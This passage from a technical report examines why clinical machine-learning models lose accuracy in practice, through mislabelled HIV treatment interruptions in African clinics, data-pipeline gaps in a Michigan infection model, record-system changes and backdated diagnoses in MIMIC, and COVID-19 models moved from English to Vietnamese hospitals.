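| Nigeria, four states (Ijaiya and colleagues) | 41,394 patients at 101 facilities, 2017–2021 | Refill missed by more than 28 days | AUROC 0.843, sensitivity 69%, specificity 82% | None reported |
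| South Africa, two districts | 445,636 patients, 2016–2018 | Attendance within 28 days of the next scheduled visit | AUROC 0.69 | Early work on the model helped to define tailored services |
| Mozambique | Clinic, geographic and satellite data | Loss to follow-up | Area under the precision-recall curve 0.65 | Projects put risk scores into clinic software from 2018; benefit still under study in 2023 |

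The Mozambican figure is an area under a precision-recall curve, which depends on how common interruptions are, so it is not comparable with an AUROC. *Prediction of First and Multiple Antiretroviral Therapy Interruptions* (Salami, Koech and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard survival model with machine learning for predicting first and repeated interruptions in Kenya. One author works in the health ministry's AIDS programme.

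A 2025 review of 12 such models, *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models*, found an average AUROC of 0.668. Researchers had tested only two of them on data from outside the original study. Even an outside test won't reveal a faulty label if the other clinics define interruptions the same way.

### When a blank field predicts an interruption

Missing data were another weakness of the first Nigerian model. About half of its patients had no recorded tuberculosis status, and patients with missing clinical data were more likely to have a recorded interruption. Ogbechie and colleagues treated a blank tuberculosis field as its own category. When they left out tuberculosis, pregnancy and breastfeeding status, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 72%. Staff had recorded only 925 women as pregnant and 191 as breastfeeding, so much of these fields'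 predictive value probably came from whether anyone had filled them in.

This pattern may reflect real dropout, because a patient who comes once and never returns gives staff fewer chances to complete the form. But careless data entry can also cause both the blank field and the missing refill record, in which case the model is partly predicting which clinics keep poor records.

Once the model was in the record system, staff entered data more carefully and left fewer blanks. This helped the clinics but changed the model's inputs, much as a new vaccination question would. It might also help explain the low scores in the field test, where none of the 25 new patients had a predicted risk above 26%, although 41% of patients in the development data had a recorded interruption. The new patients may also have been healthier when they started therapy.

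### How a move becomes an interruption

Suppose a woman starts therapy at clinic A and then moves to another town. The label goes wrong in five steps:

1. She registers at clinic B, which gives her a new patient number. She may use a different name or say that she is a new patient, because she fears that staff will think her uncommitted.
2. Clinic A receives no notice of the move. Her appointment there passes, and 28 days later the software records an interruption.
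3. Developers train a model on clinic A's records. Her age, address and attendance become an example of a patient who stopped treatment.
4. The model gives high scores to other people who resemble her, including many who are likely to move.
5. The developers test it on other patients from the same records. Some of those have also moved, and the records count them as interruptions too, so the test marks the model's mistakes as correct predictions.

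Researchers call such a move an undocumented or silent transfer. If each patient has only one outcome, the model estimates this sum:

P(recorded interruption | X) = P(stopped | X) + P(moved | X) + P(died | X) + P(visit not entered | X)

A programme that offers counselling mainly needs to know each patient's chance of stopping. Suppose one patient has a 5% chance of stopping and a 25% chance of moving, and another has a 20% chance of stopping and a 2% chance of moving. If no other outcome adds to the score, the model scores them at 30% and 22%. A counsellor who relied on these scores and had time for one patient would choose the first, although the second is four times as likely to stop. More records of the same kind would make both scores more precise but leave them in the same order.

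Distance is one feature that could mislead a model in this way. Geng, Glidden and colleagues (2011), in *Retention in Care and Connection to Care among HIV-Infected Patients*, interviewed 48 people whom a clinic in Mbarara, Uganda, had recorded as lost. The odds that a person was in care elsewhere rose by 30% for every extra 10 km between home and the clinic. The sample is small, but the finding makes sense because people who live far away have more reason to find a nearer clinic. The four-state Nigerian model relied partly on where patients lived, and Ijaiya and colleagues acknowledge that some patients with a recorded interruption have moved to another facility.

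A patient who is about to move may also need attention, because moving often involves a gap in treatment. Sikazwe, Eshun-Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Retention and viral suppression in a cohort of HIV patients*, estimated that in Lusaka, Zambia, 71% of patients recorded as lost had unsuppressed virus, compared with 18% of those in care at their original clinic. Unsuppressed virus was also common among people who had transferred unofficially.

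A warning that a patient is likely to change clinics could therefore be useful, but staff should respond to it differently than to a warning that a patient may stop care, and a single risk score does not separate the two. In *Retention in Care and Patient-Reported Reasons for Undocumented Transfer or Stopping Care*, Geng, Odeny and colleagues (2016) asked 190 lost patients in East Africa why they had not returned. Of the 112 who were in care elsewhere, 57% said that transport to the new clinic was easier or cheaper. Of the 78 who had stopped care, 76% gave psychological or social reasons, such as stigma or feeling well. The first group needed a referral and enough drugs for the move, while the second would probably have benefited more from counselling.

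### What happened to the patients recorded as lost

To find out what a missing record means, researchers have drawn random samples of lost patients and gone to look for them. Their findings provide a reference standard from outside the clinic's records.

The East African study covered 18,081 adults who started therapy at 14 clinics in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. The clinics counted 3,250 of them as lost because they were more than 90 days late for an appointment. Geng and colleagues searched for 579 of these lost patients and found out whether they were alive or dead in 497 cases. Of those 497, 157 (32%) had died. Of the 190 living patients they interviewed in person, 59% were in care at another clinic and 41% were not in care.

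In Zambia, Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, started with 165,464 adults at 64 facilities, 28,111 of whom were lost by the same 90-day rule. They selected 2,892 lost patients at 32 of the facilities. *The effect of tracer contact on return to care* describes the search. Tracers first checked the paper file for a death or a recent visit that was missing from the electronic record. If they found neither, they telephoned and made at least three attempts to reach the patient in person. They learned what had happened to 2,163 people:

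- 836 (39%) were in care at their original clinic.
- 457 (21%) had moved to another clinic.
- 412 (19%) had died.
- 255 (12%) were alive and out of care.
- 203 (9%) were alive, but the tracers could not establish whether they were in care.

The largest group had not left care. Some had probably returned late, after the researchers drew up the list, and others had attended visits that nobody recorded. Only about one in eight patients had definitely stopped treatment and were still alive.

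The next table shows how much the tracing changed the estimates for two years. "In care" includes people at any clinic.

| | From clinic records | After tracing |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa, new patients: in care | 71% | 83% |
| East Africa, new patients: died | 3% | 12% |
| Zambia, all patients: in care | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Zambia, new patients: in care | 42.7% | 77.3% |
| Zambia, all patients: died | 1.9% | 7.0% |
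| Zambia, new patients: died | 2.1% | 8.3% |

The records understated how many patients stayed in care and greatly understated how many died. The exact size of the correction is less certain. The Zambian death figures come from Holmes and colleagues. Sikazwe and colleagues used a different method on the same cohort and estimated that 13.1% of new patients had died.

"Lost" also means different things in different places and periods. In *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, a 2008 study, 40 of 68 lost patients (59%) had died, about three times the share in Zambia. Even within the East African study, the corrected share of patients still in care after two years ranged from 66% in Morogoro, Tanzania, to 91% in Mbarara. A model trained on "lost" patients may therefore have learned mostly about deaths in one place and mostly about moves in another. If the mix of deaths and moves changes, concept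 shift can occur even if the software's definition of "lost" stays the same.

As a rough illustration, if the first Nigerian model flagged 1,000 patients, 830 would have a recorded interruption at its measured accuracy of 83%. If these 830 had the same outcomes as the traced Zambian patients, about 98 would be alive and out of care, 175 in care at another clinic and 321 still at their original one. The real figures for Nigeria could be very different, partly because the Zambian patients were at least 90 days late, compared with 28 in Nigeria. Ogbechie and colleagues did not trace anyone, so their 83% figure cannot show how many of the flagged patients had really stopped treatment.

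### Weighting the sample back to the whole clinic

The Mbarara clinic had started 3,628 patients on therapy and counted 829 (23%) as lost because it had not seen them for at least six months. A tracker looked for 128 of the lost patients and learned whether 111 of them were alive or dead. To correct for the losses, each of those 111 can therefore represent about 7.47 lost patients (829 / 111).

Of the 111, 32 had died. Multiplying by 7.47 gives an estimate of 239 deaths among all the lost patients. The other 79 were alive, and the tracker interviewed 48 of them, of whom 35 were in care elsewhere and 13 were not. For the remaining 31, the tracker had spoken only to relatives or neighbours, and could not ask them about HIV care without revealing the patient's diagnosis. The researchers therefore calculated two limits:

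- If none of the 31 were in care, 35 × 7.47 = 261 lost patients were in care elsewhere and 44 × 7.47 = 329 had stopped.
- If all 31 were in care, 66 × 7.47 = 493 were in care elsewhere and 13 × 7.47 = 97 had stopped.

Of all 3,628 patients, between 2.7% and 9.1% were alive and out of care, not 23%. Geng and colleagues also accounted for how long each person had been on therapy. Their estimate of the share of patients still in care after two years rose from 68.9% to between 78.9% and 86.2%.

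The weights need more care when several clinics trace different shares of their lost patients. Suppose tracers find 50 of 100 lost patients at a small clinic and 50 of 1,000 at a large one. Ten of those found at the small clinic and 25 of those found at the large one have moved. By a simple count, 35% have moved. But each person found at the small clinic represents two lost patients and each person found at the large clinic represents 20, so the correct estimate is (10 × 2 + 25 × 20) / 1,100, or 47%. The Zambian researchers used weights of this kind because they had sampled a larger share of lost patients at small facilities. The percentages in the list of 2,163 people above are simple counts, so they differ slightly from the weighted results. For example, 19% of the people found had died, but the weighted estimate for all lost patients was 17%.

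The method assumes that the people tracers found resemble those they did not, which is questionable because people who have moved far away are harder to find. In Zambia, tracers could not find out what had happened to a quarter of the sample, and their success rate ranged from 54% to 93% across sites. They also relied on patients' own accounts of whether they were in care. Such accounts can be checked, as in *Understanding patient transfers across multiple clinics in Zambia*, which covers patients whose reported moves researchers verified at the new clinic.

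Linking records may find different lost patients than tracing does. In *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy*, lost patients whom tracers found in five southern African countries had a higher death rate than patients still in care, while those whom researchers found by linking records in South Africa's Western Cape had a lower one. The two groups come from different places, so the search method is only one possible explanation for the difference.

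### Did electronic records improve data in Kenyan HIV clinics?

Better software is one possible remedy. Odeny (2022), in *Evaluation of Electronic Medical Record Implementation and Data Quality in HIV Programs*, studied 187 Kenyan facilities that introduced electronic records for HIV care, using their quarterly figures in DHIS2 from January 2011 to June 2018. The outcome was a discrepancy score based on eight checks, with a higher score meaning less consistent data. One check was whether the number of patients on therapy equaled the sum of the numbers in each age group.

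Odeny compared the level and trend of the score before and after each facility's change, leaving out the first 18 months to give staff time to adapt. The score started at about 0.075 and was 0.012 higher after the change (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.048), and its trend stayed almost the same. Electronic records had no measurable effect on the consistency of the totals, although the interval includes a fairly large improvement relative to the starting score.

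One likely reason is that paper remained in use. By mid-2018, only about 23% of the facilities due to switch from paper to electronic records had fully done so, while 75% used both. In a 2017 survey of 115 facilities, more than half filled in paper forms first and typed the data in afterwards, which adds a step at which the record of a visit can be lost.

The choice of software may matter too. Facilities using KenyaEMR scored better than those using its competitor, IQCare, and facilities with more than 500 patients scored worse than smaller ones. These comparisons come from a single quarter, so other differences between the facilities could explain them.

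The study did not test the patient records that an interruption model would learn from. Like DHIS2's validation rules, its checks tested only whether figures agreed with each other, so they could miss visits that nobody had entered. Odeny's results therefore do not show whether individual records improved, but they do suggest that a ministry should not assume its data improved as soon as the software arrived.

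### When the money for record-keeping stops

In 2025 the United States cut much of its foreign aid and closed its development agency, USAID. HIV records depended heavily on this aid. Odeny reports that the US AIDS programme, PEPFAR, had paid for electronic records in HIV clinics throughout Kenya. PEPFAR had also funded the support for the 64 Zambian facilities and, through USAID, the programme behind the four-state Nigerian model.

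The Nigerian, Zambian and Kenyan data all predate the cuts, so they cannot show how many clinics stopped entering records or for how long. But the consequences of a gap in the records are fairly easy to work out from how these models define an interruption.

In a hypothetical programme, 1,000 patients are due for a refill in one month. Of these, 900 return in time and 100 do not. The programme then loses some of its data clerks, and the rest enter only 60% of the visits.

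| | All visits entered | 60% of visits entered | 60% entered and real interruptions double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who return | 900 | 900 | 800 |
| Visits in the record | 900 | 540 | 480 |
| Recorded interruptions | 100 | 460 | 520 |
| Real interruptions | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the second column, 360 people who collected their drugs on time have a false interruption in their records. As with the malaria forecasts, a model that predicted the true rate would seem wrong, and retraining it on these labels would raise its predictions to match the rate inflated by missing data.

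The inputs would be wrong as well. Past attendance was among the strongest predictors in the four-state Nigerian model, so the 360 patients would probably get higher risk scores at their next visit. There may now be fewer counsellors, and they would spend time on people who had never missed a refill.

A funding cut can also cause real interruptions, for example by closing a clinic or ending home visits. In the last column, real interruptions double, but recorded interruptions rise by only 13%, from 460 to 520. Managers who knew that the clerks had left might dismiss the whole increase as a data problem. If a clinic closed and its patients registered elsewhere under new numbers, its records would show a sudden rise in interruptions, and the other clinics' records would show a sudden rise in new patients.

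If staff clear a data-entry backlog six months later, many of the false interruptions will disappear from the live system but remain in any copy that developers took in the meantime. Before training on data from those months, developers could compare a sample of apparent interruptions with the paper files, which was the Zambian tracers' first step.

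## A hospital infection model in Michigan: measuring the effect of the data pipeline

When an HIV clinic clears a backlog of unentered visits, its records no longer match the data a model received earlier. The same thing happens in hospitals with good software. Nurses enter some measurements late, laboratories add to their results, and coders finalise diagnoses after the patient has gone home. Developers usually train and test a model on the finished record, but in use the model has only the data that have arrived by the morning it runs. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the resulting loss of accuracy at University of Michigan Health, a teaching hospital system with more than 1,000 beds.

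The model estimates an inpatient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals and often follows antibiotic treatment. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the patient received a particular drug, and it gives each patient a new score every day. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, of which 0.9% led to an infection. From July 2020 to June 2021, they ran it in a silent trial on 26,864 stays.

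A hospital stay counted as an infection if the patient had a positive stool test. Clinicians ordered the test when they suspected the disease, so infected patients who weren't tested counted as uninfected.

### Two routes from the bedside to the model

The training data came from a research warehouse. Each night, software copied most of the data in the hospital's record system, made by Epic, into a reporting database. A second transfer then reorganised the data and moved them to the warehouse. New entries typically took between a day and a week to arrive. That delay is fine for research but too long for a daily risk score, which needs the current stay's drugs and test results.

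The team therefore built a second, live route. Custom software fetched medications, vital signs and ward locations from the record system with a delay of less than eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift. Existing connections supplied laboratory results and admissions. The live route still relied partly on the warehouse for data on a patient's earlier stays.

Both routes used the same procedure to turn the data into the 8,070 inputs, but they identified inpatients differently. The warehouse query used a patient-type code. Because that code can change during a stay, the live route used the hospital's list of occupied beds instead.

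### Separating the year from the route

The model's last test on warehouse data covered July 2019 to June 2020, and its live performance was measured a year later. Any difference between the two results could come from the change in year or from the change in the route the data took to the model. To separate these effects, the researchers later extracted from the warehouse the same 2020–21 stays that the model had scored live.

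Let p be a measure of performance for which higher is better. W₁ stands for the 2019–20 warehouse data, W₂ for the 2020–21 warehouse data and L₂ for the 2020–21 live data. The performance gap is p(W₁) − p(L₂). Subtracting p(W₂) and adding it back splits the gap in two:

p(W₁) − p(L₂) = [p(W₁) − p(W₂)] + [p(W₂) − p(L₂)]

The first bracket compares two years using the same data route, so it reflects changes in patients and care. The second compares the same hospital stays using two data routes, so it measures infrastructure shift.

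| | 2019–20, warehouse | 2020–21, warehouse | 2020–21, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 25,341 | 26,864 | 26,864 |
| Infections | 157 | 188 | 188 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

For AUROC, time contributed 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005 and infrastructure contributed 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016, for a total gap of 0.011. The second year's patients were slightly easier to rank, but using live data lowered AUROC by more than this raised it. A hospital that looked only at the total gap would have underestimated the effect of its data feed.

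The total gap was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056), and neither was the infrastructure part. To calculate the intervals, Ötles and colleagues resampled each dataset independently. Because W₂ and L₂ contain the same stays, resampling them in pairs would probably have given a more precise estimate of the infrastructure part.

Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual outcomes, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers assessed it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none). The score worsened by 0.023 between the two years and by only 0.003 between the two routes, and the combined gap was statistically significant. The paper's abstract attributes the performance gap mainly to infrastructure, which is true only for AUROC.

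The Brier scores are also poor in absolute terms. Assigning every patient the average risk of 0.7% would give a score of about 0.007. The model's predicted risks were therefore far too high to read as probabilities, although they could still rank patients. At an alert threshold based on predictions from 2018–19, 3.6% of flagged patients developed the infection in 2019–20, compared with 2.6% in the live test. Staff acting on the live alerts would have had to treat about 38 patients as high-risk for each one who became infected, up from 28 the year before.

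The time part might well differ in other years, because the live test took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the hospital opened new units and saw fewer patients in some existing ones. There was no live feed in 2019–20, so the data cannot show whether the infrastructure part stays the same from year to year.

### Tracing the gap to particular inputs

For each stay, the researchers compared the highest score from the live route with the highest from the warehouse. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9. In 46 stays, or 0.2%, the two scores differed by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

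Most of these extreme differences came from missing scores. The model failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and a fault in the admissions feed delayed some of the data between mid-December and February. Of the 46 stays, 41 included many days without a score, nearly always more than seven. If a patient's risk peaked on one of those days, the live route missed the peak. So few stays hardly affect an annual AUROC, even though the model was effectively switched off for these patients for a week or more.

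The inputs differed far more often than the scores. Of the 8,070 inputs, 6,178 (77%) differed between the routes on at least one patient-day, and 1,612 (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Many of these differences were harmless because the model gave those inputs little weight.

To find which differences between the live and warehouse data mattered, the team used a feature-swap analysis. They replaced one group of inputs in the live data with the warehouse values for the same patients and days, then recalculated the AUROC. If it rose, the live version of that group had been lowering accuracy. They did this halfway through the trial, with data from 10 July to 21 December 2020, when the live AUROC was 0.769.

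| Inputs replaced with warehouse values | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications from earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Ward locations | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Diagnoses from earlier stays | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

No other group changed the result by more than 0.001. The smaller changes in the table could easily be chance, since half a year contains perhaps a hundred infections. The effect of medication history is larger than the entire infrastructure effect for the full year. This is possible because the periods differ and the effects of separate swaps need not sum to the total effect.

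Medication history caused the most trouble, even though a patient's past prescriptions should be settled. The model uses 90 days of history, and the warehouse could be up to a week behind, so the live route had to join warehouse tables to its own tables to cover the most recent days. It also had to identify which earlier visits were inpatient stays, using the patient-type codes that can change. The swap made almost no difference to today's laboratory results, where a manager looking for weak points in the feed would probably have started.

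Ötles and colleagues attribute some of the differences to engineering mistakes. For example, both routes received the same ward locations but translated them into codes differently, which the hospital can fix by using the same processing code for both. They attribute other differences to staff changing the record over time. Doctors cancel or alter drug orders, the start and end dates of a treatment move, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. Better software can't make those data final any sooner, so the team changed the model to use records of drugs actually given, which arrive later than orders but change less.

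Michigan later put a version of the model into routine use. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) compared the year before the rollout with the year after. The infection rate went from 5.76 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while use of piperacillin-tazobactam, an antibiotic linked to the infection, fell by 16%. Of 17 clinicians interviewed, 10 could not recall what the model's alerts said. Tang and colleagues also report infrastructure problems, but found fitting the model into clinical work far harder. An AUROC loss of 0.016 probably mattered less than clinicians ignoring the alerts.

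### When a hospital replaces its record system

Michigan's two routes drew on the same record system. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that a change of system can harm a model's performance much more. The study used MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The public version disguises the dates of care, so most researchers had tested their models on a random mix of years. Nestor's team obtained the real years for 21,877 stays, which allowed them to train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones.

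In 2008 the hospital switched from the CareVue system to MetaVision, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate went from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the old codes therefore received no heart rate for patients who arrived after the switch, even though the monitors were working as before. The software then filled in the gap, as it would for a patient whose heart rate had not been measured.

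The researchers trained four types of model to predict death in intensive care from data on a patient's first 24 hours, and retrained them for each test year on all earlier data. With the original codes, the AUROC of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Its AUROC for predicting a stay of more than three days fell by 0.10. Annual retraining did not quickly fix the problem, probably because most of the training data was still in the old format. Only a neural network designed to handle missing values began to recover, after about two years of new data.

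To fix this, experts grouped 181 codes into 68 concepts by clinical meaning, converted the units and averaged the values, so that heart rate was a single input whichever system had recorded it. They also combined three different measurements of blood glucose. The random forest's largest drop decreased from 0.29 to 0.06 for deaths and from 0.10 to 0.03 for long stays. In the other three models, the largest drop for deaths had been 0.13 to 0.22 and was now 0.01 to 0.13.

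The two systems did not record the same stays in parallel, so nobody can split this drop in performance as the Michigan researchers split theirs. But the grouped and ungrouped models used the same patients and years, and grouping removed about four-fifths of the random forest's drop. Most of that drop must therefore have come from the codes, not from sicker patients or new treatments.

Testing on a random mix of years hid much of the problem. With the original codes, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on the random mix but averaged 0.76 when tested on later years. With grouped codes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85. Nestor and colleagues caution that their groups are specific to MIMIC, so another hospital would need clinicians to draw up its own. Automatic grouping based on the codes' descriptions helped some models but not others, and no grouping can recover results that were never received.

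### Late data and data from the future

The infrastructure part of Michigan's performance gap combines two problems. A live feed can lose information the hospital already had, which engineers can fix. The warehouse can also contain information that nobody had yet when the model made its prediction. In that case, the live figure of 0.767 is right and the warehouse figure of 0.783 is too high.

In *EHR2Trace*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-IV to measure the second problem. MIMIC-IV is a newer version of the Boston database that often records both when something happened and when the result became available. They trained models on records from 131,007 patients to predict death during a hospital stay or within a day of discharge. One model was given only the information available six hours after admission. For another, they dated all of the stay's diagnoses to the moment of admission,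 as can happen when software converts billing tables that list diagnoses without times.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC at six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Only what was available | 0.642 |
| Only what was available | Only what was available | 0.829 |

A developer with only the backdated records would see the score of 0.965 and expect an excellent model. In use, the model would score about 0.642, well below what a model trained on accurate timestamps could achieve, because it had learned to rely on diagnoses that do not exist yet at six hours. Ordinary delays in receiving data did much less harm. A model trained on everything that had happened by six hours, including results not yet available, scored within 0.012 of the model trained only on available data.

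Such backdating is common in research. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review by Ramadan and colleagues of 92 studies that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of the same hospital stay. In 37 of them (40%), the researchers used diagnosis codes that the hospital finalised only after discharge. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing the information that was visible when the model made its prediction and freezing it for the test.

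That depends on the hospital having recorded when each item arrived. Yang and colleagues had to assume the arrival time for 11% of dated events in MIMIC-IV, 51% in a dataset from Johns Hopkins, and 99.8% in one from the University of Colorado. Even in MIMIC-IV, they simulated a live feed from stored timestamps, so their experiment could not capture outages or mistranslated codes like those in Michigan.

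### Other live tests since Michigan

Several other teams have compared a model's live performance with an earlier test, with varying results. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025), Kim, Schwede and colleagues ran a model at Stanford that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a harmful mutation. They carefully matched the live inputs to the warehouse inputs, but some differences remained, and a software update renamed some medications during the study. The AUROC was still encouraging, at 0.76 in the earlier test and 0.77 live. However, the team planned for only about 100 live cases, and the interval for the live figure, 0.66 to 0.87, is too wide to reveal a loss as small as Michigan's.

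*From prediction to practice* describes another model, which predicts missed MRI appointments. Its AUROC was 0.61 in a 13-month silent test, down from 0.65. The strongest predictor concerned the reason for the appointment. Between 2015 and 2019, about 13–15% of appointments had no reason recorded, and that share later fell to 5–6%. Better record-keeping may therefore have contributed to the model's decline, along with changes in the kinds of scan doctors requested.

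In *Validation is not enough*, the AUROC of one deployed system fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after its first six months in use. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, fell from 1.01 to 0.71. As in Michigan, calibration worsened more than ranking. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* reports a modest but significant fall in AUROC for a model that predicts deaths after surgery, though the live test covered a different mix of patients from the training data. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. It did worse on 884 live notes in 2025 than in earlier tests, a decline its developers attribute to changes in documentation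 and case mix.

These comparisons all give a total gap, and the explanations for it are informed guesses. To measure how much of the gap comes from the data pipeline, the teams would need to extract the data from the live period a second time, as in Michigan.

A developer can sometimes find a mismatch without running a test. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside model whose training extract contained no prescriptions, so two medication inputs were zero in all 1.75 million training examples. The live feed includes prescriptions and would fill both inputs with real values, which a neural network trained only on zeros has not learned to use. The developers' rule is to keep both inputs at zero until they can retrain the model on data that include prescriptions. They can't measure how much harm the mismatch would do without the prescription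 data missing from the extract.

Hospitals can also avoid some mismatches by using the same rules to build a model's inputs in daily use as in training. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model in Amsterdam that does this, running at six each morning on data from the hospital's analytics platform. This should prevent the sort of coding difference that affected Michigan's ward locations, though the model will still lack any data that staff have not yet entered.

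### Why a site with one feed cannot repeat the comparison

The Michigan method needs two routes to the same patients' data, one live and one that provides a more complete record later. The hospital must store the live scores and, for a feature swap, the inputs behind them, then wait before extracting the data again. Most changes to Michigan's warehouse records happened within 30 days of discharge, but some of the study's data were more recent than that, and the researchers note that a later extraction could have shown a larger gap. Someone must also match the two versions of each patient-day and know which patients became infected.

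Suppose a district hospital has a single feed that permanently loses 30% of its laboratory results. If staff extract last year's data again, they will get the same records with the same gaps. The model will produce the same scores, so p(W₂) and p(L₂) will be equal and the infrastructure part will be zero, however many patients the model has missed because of the lost results. The whole decline since the developer's original test would then be counted in the time part, and managers might conclude that their patients had changed.

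A hospital that saves a copy of each day's inputs can do slightly better. It can compare the copy with a later extraction to find entries that arrived late or that staff changed afterwards, but not results that never arrived. Without a saved copy it can't make this comparison, because record systems often overwrite old values. Ötles and colleagues call for systems that can show what the database looked like at any past moment, which even their own well-resourced hospital lacked.

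Small numbers of infections are a further obstacle. Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues tested such models at two large academic centres, where there are enough infections to study (*Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile*). Michigan had 188 cases, too few to establish that its live feed had made the model worse. A hospital with 2,000 eligible stays a year and the same infection rate would have about 14.

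## COVID-19 models moved from British hospitals to Vietnam

The Michigan researchers could compare two data routes using the same patients' data. When a model moves to another country, however, the patients, equipment and record systems all change at once. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a COVID-19 model built on English hospital records and tested it at two hospitals in Vietnam. The model had worked fairly well in England but did little better than chance in Vietnam.

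### The model and the hospitals

The researchers designed the model for triage, to help staff decide whom to isolate while they waited hours for results from PCR tests, the laboratory standard for detecting the virus. The model calculated a score from vital signs and a first blood test. The researchers trained it on Oxford emergency patients, matching each of 701 people who tested positive in the first wave with 20 people of similar age from among 114,957 who had come to the hospital before December 2019. Those earlier patients could not have had COVID-19, so the patchy testing of early 2020 did not affect their labels.

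The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi. Their data came from a critical-care registry, which held 14 of the 25 variables in the original English model: five vital signs, haemoglobin, haematocrit, white cells, platelets, bilirubin, sodium, potassium, creatinine and urea. It lacked the other 11, including C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and counts of each type of white cell. The researchers therefore trained new models on the 14 shared variables. They replaced patients' missing values with the population median and set the threshold on Oxford data to give a sensitivity of about 85%.

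| Test hospitals | Patients | With COVID-19 | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | 8.8% | 0.784–0.803 | 72% |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 5.3% | 0.812–0.817 | 84% |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 4.3% | 0.757–0.776 | 69% |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 12.2% | 0.773–0.804 | 69% |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,820 | 74.7% | 0.577 | 91% |
| Hanoi | 1,611 | 65.4% | 0.515 | 83% |

The English AUROCs are ranges across three types of model. The other results are for a small neural network, the type that did best in Vietnam.

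The model's sensitivity was high in Vietnam only because it flagged almost every patient. Its specificity was 14% in Ho Chi Minh City and 16% in Hanoi. In Ho Chi Minh City, it flagged about 90% of patients, and 76% of those had COVID-19, compared with 75% of all patients. In Hanoi, the rate was 65% among both flagged patients and all patients, so flagged patients were no more likely than average to have COVID-19.

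Other COVID-19 models have transferred better. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.84 in low- and middle-income countries for two models that predict which COVID-19 patients will become severely ill or die, although performance varied between countries. Models that predict severity may transfer more easily than models that diagnose COVID-19, because signs of severe illness are similar everywhere, while the signs that distinguish COVID-19 depend on what the other patients have.

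### Which causes the study can separate

The effect of the missing variables is easiest to isolate. In earlier studies of the same English patients, models with all the variables had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.89. With only 14 variables, the range was 0.76 to 0.82. The model used the same 14 variables in Vietnam, so the further fall there must have other causes.

The list of available variables can depend on who extracts the data. *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) also used data from 1,820 patients at the Ho Chi Minh City hospital. Its dataset included counts of each type of white cell, which the registry lacked, but the paper lists urea and bilirubin as not routinely measured on admission. The two teams may have drawn on different databases.

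The higher share of infected patients cannot explain the drop in AUROC. It would not have changed AUROC, sensitivity or specificity if infected and uninfected patients had each resembled their counterparts in England.

But the uninfected patients in Oxford and Vietnam were very different. In the Oxford training data, they had come to an emergency department for any reason, including injuries. In Vietnam, they were often critically ill with another infection, such as bacterial pneumonia. Fever and fast breathing help distinguish COVID-19 from an injury, but much less from bacterial pneumonia. The timing and purpose of the blood tests may also have differed. English staff took them when patients arrived at the emergency department, while the Vietnamese hospitals received severe cases from elsewhere and may have recorded their first results later in the illness.

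The Vietnamese data also had measurement problems. The lowest haemoglobin value was 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life. Somebody had probably entered an ordinary result of 11 grams per decilitre without converting it. The researchers kept such values because they wanted to test the model on real records.

Yang, Clifton and colleagues found that respiratory rate and temperature differed most between the English hospitals and the one in Ho Chi Minh City. They suggest that busy staff may not have counted breaths carefully, and note that the Vietnamese hospital used non-digital armpit thermometers. But sicker patients also breathe faster, so the difference in respiratory rate could be real. When the team left temperature out of a neural network trained on data from both countries, its AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City rose from 0.72 to 0.77. Leaving out respiratory rate lowered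 it to 0.69. This is some evidence that the temperature readings were not comparable, but the test included only about 90 uninfected patients.

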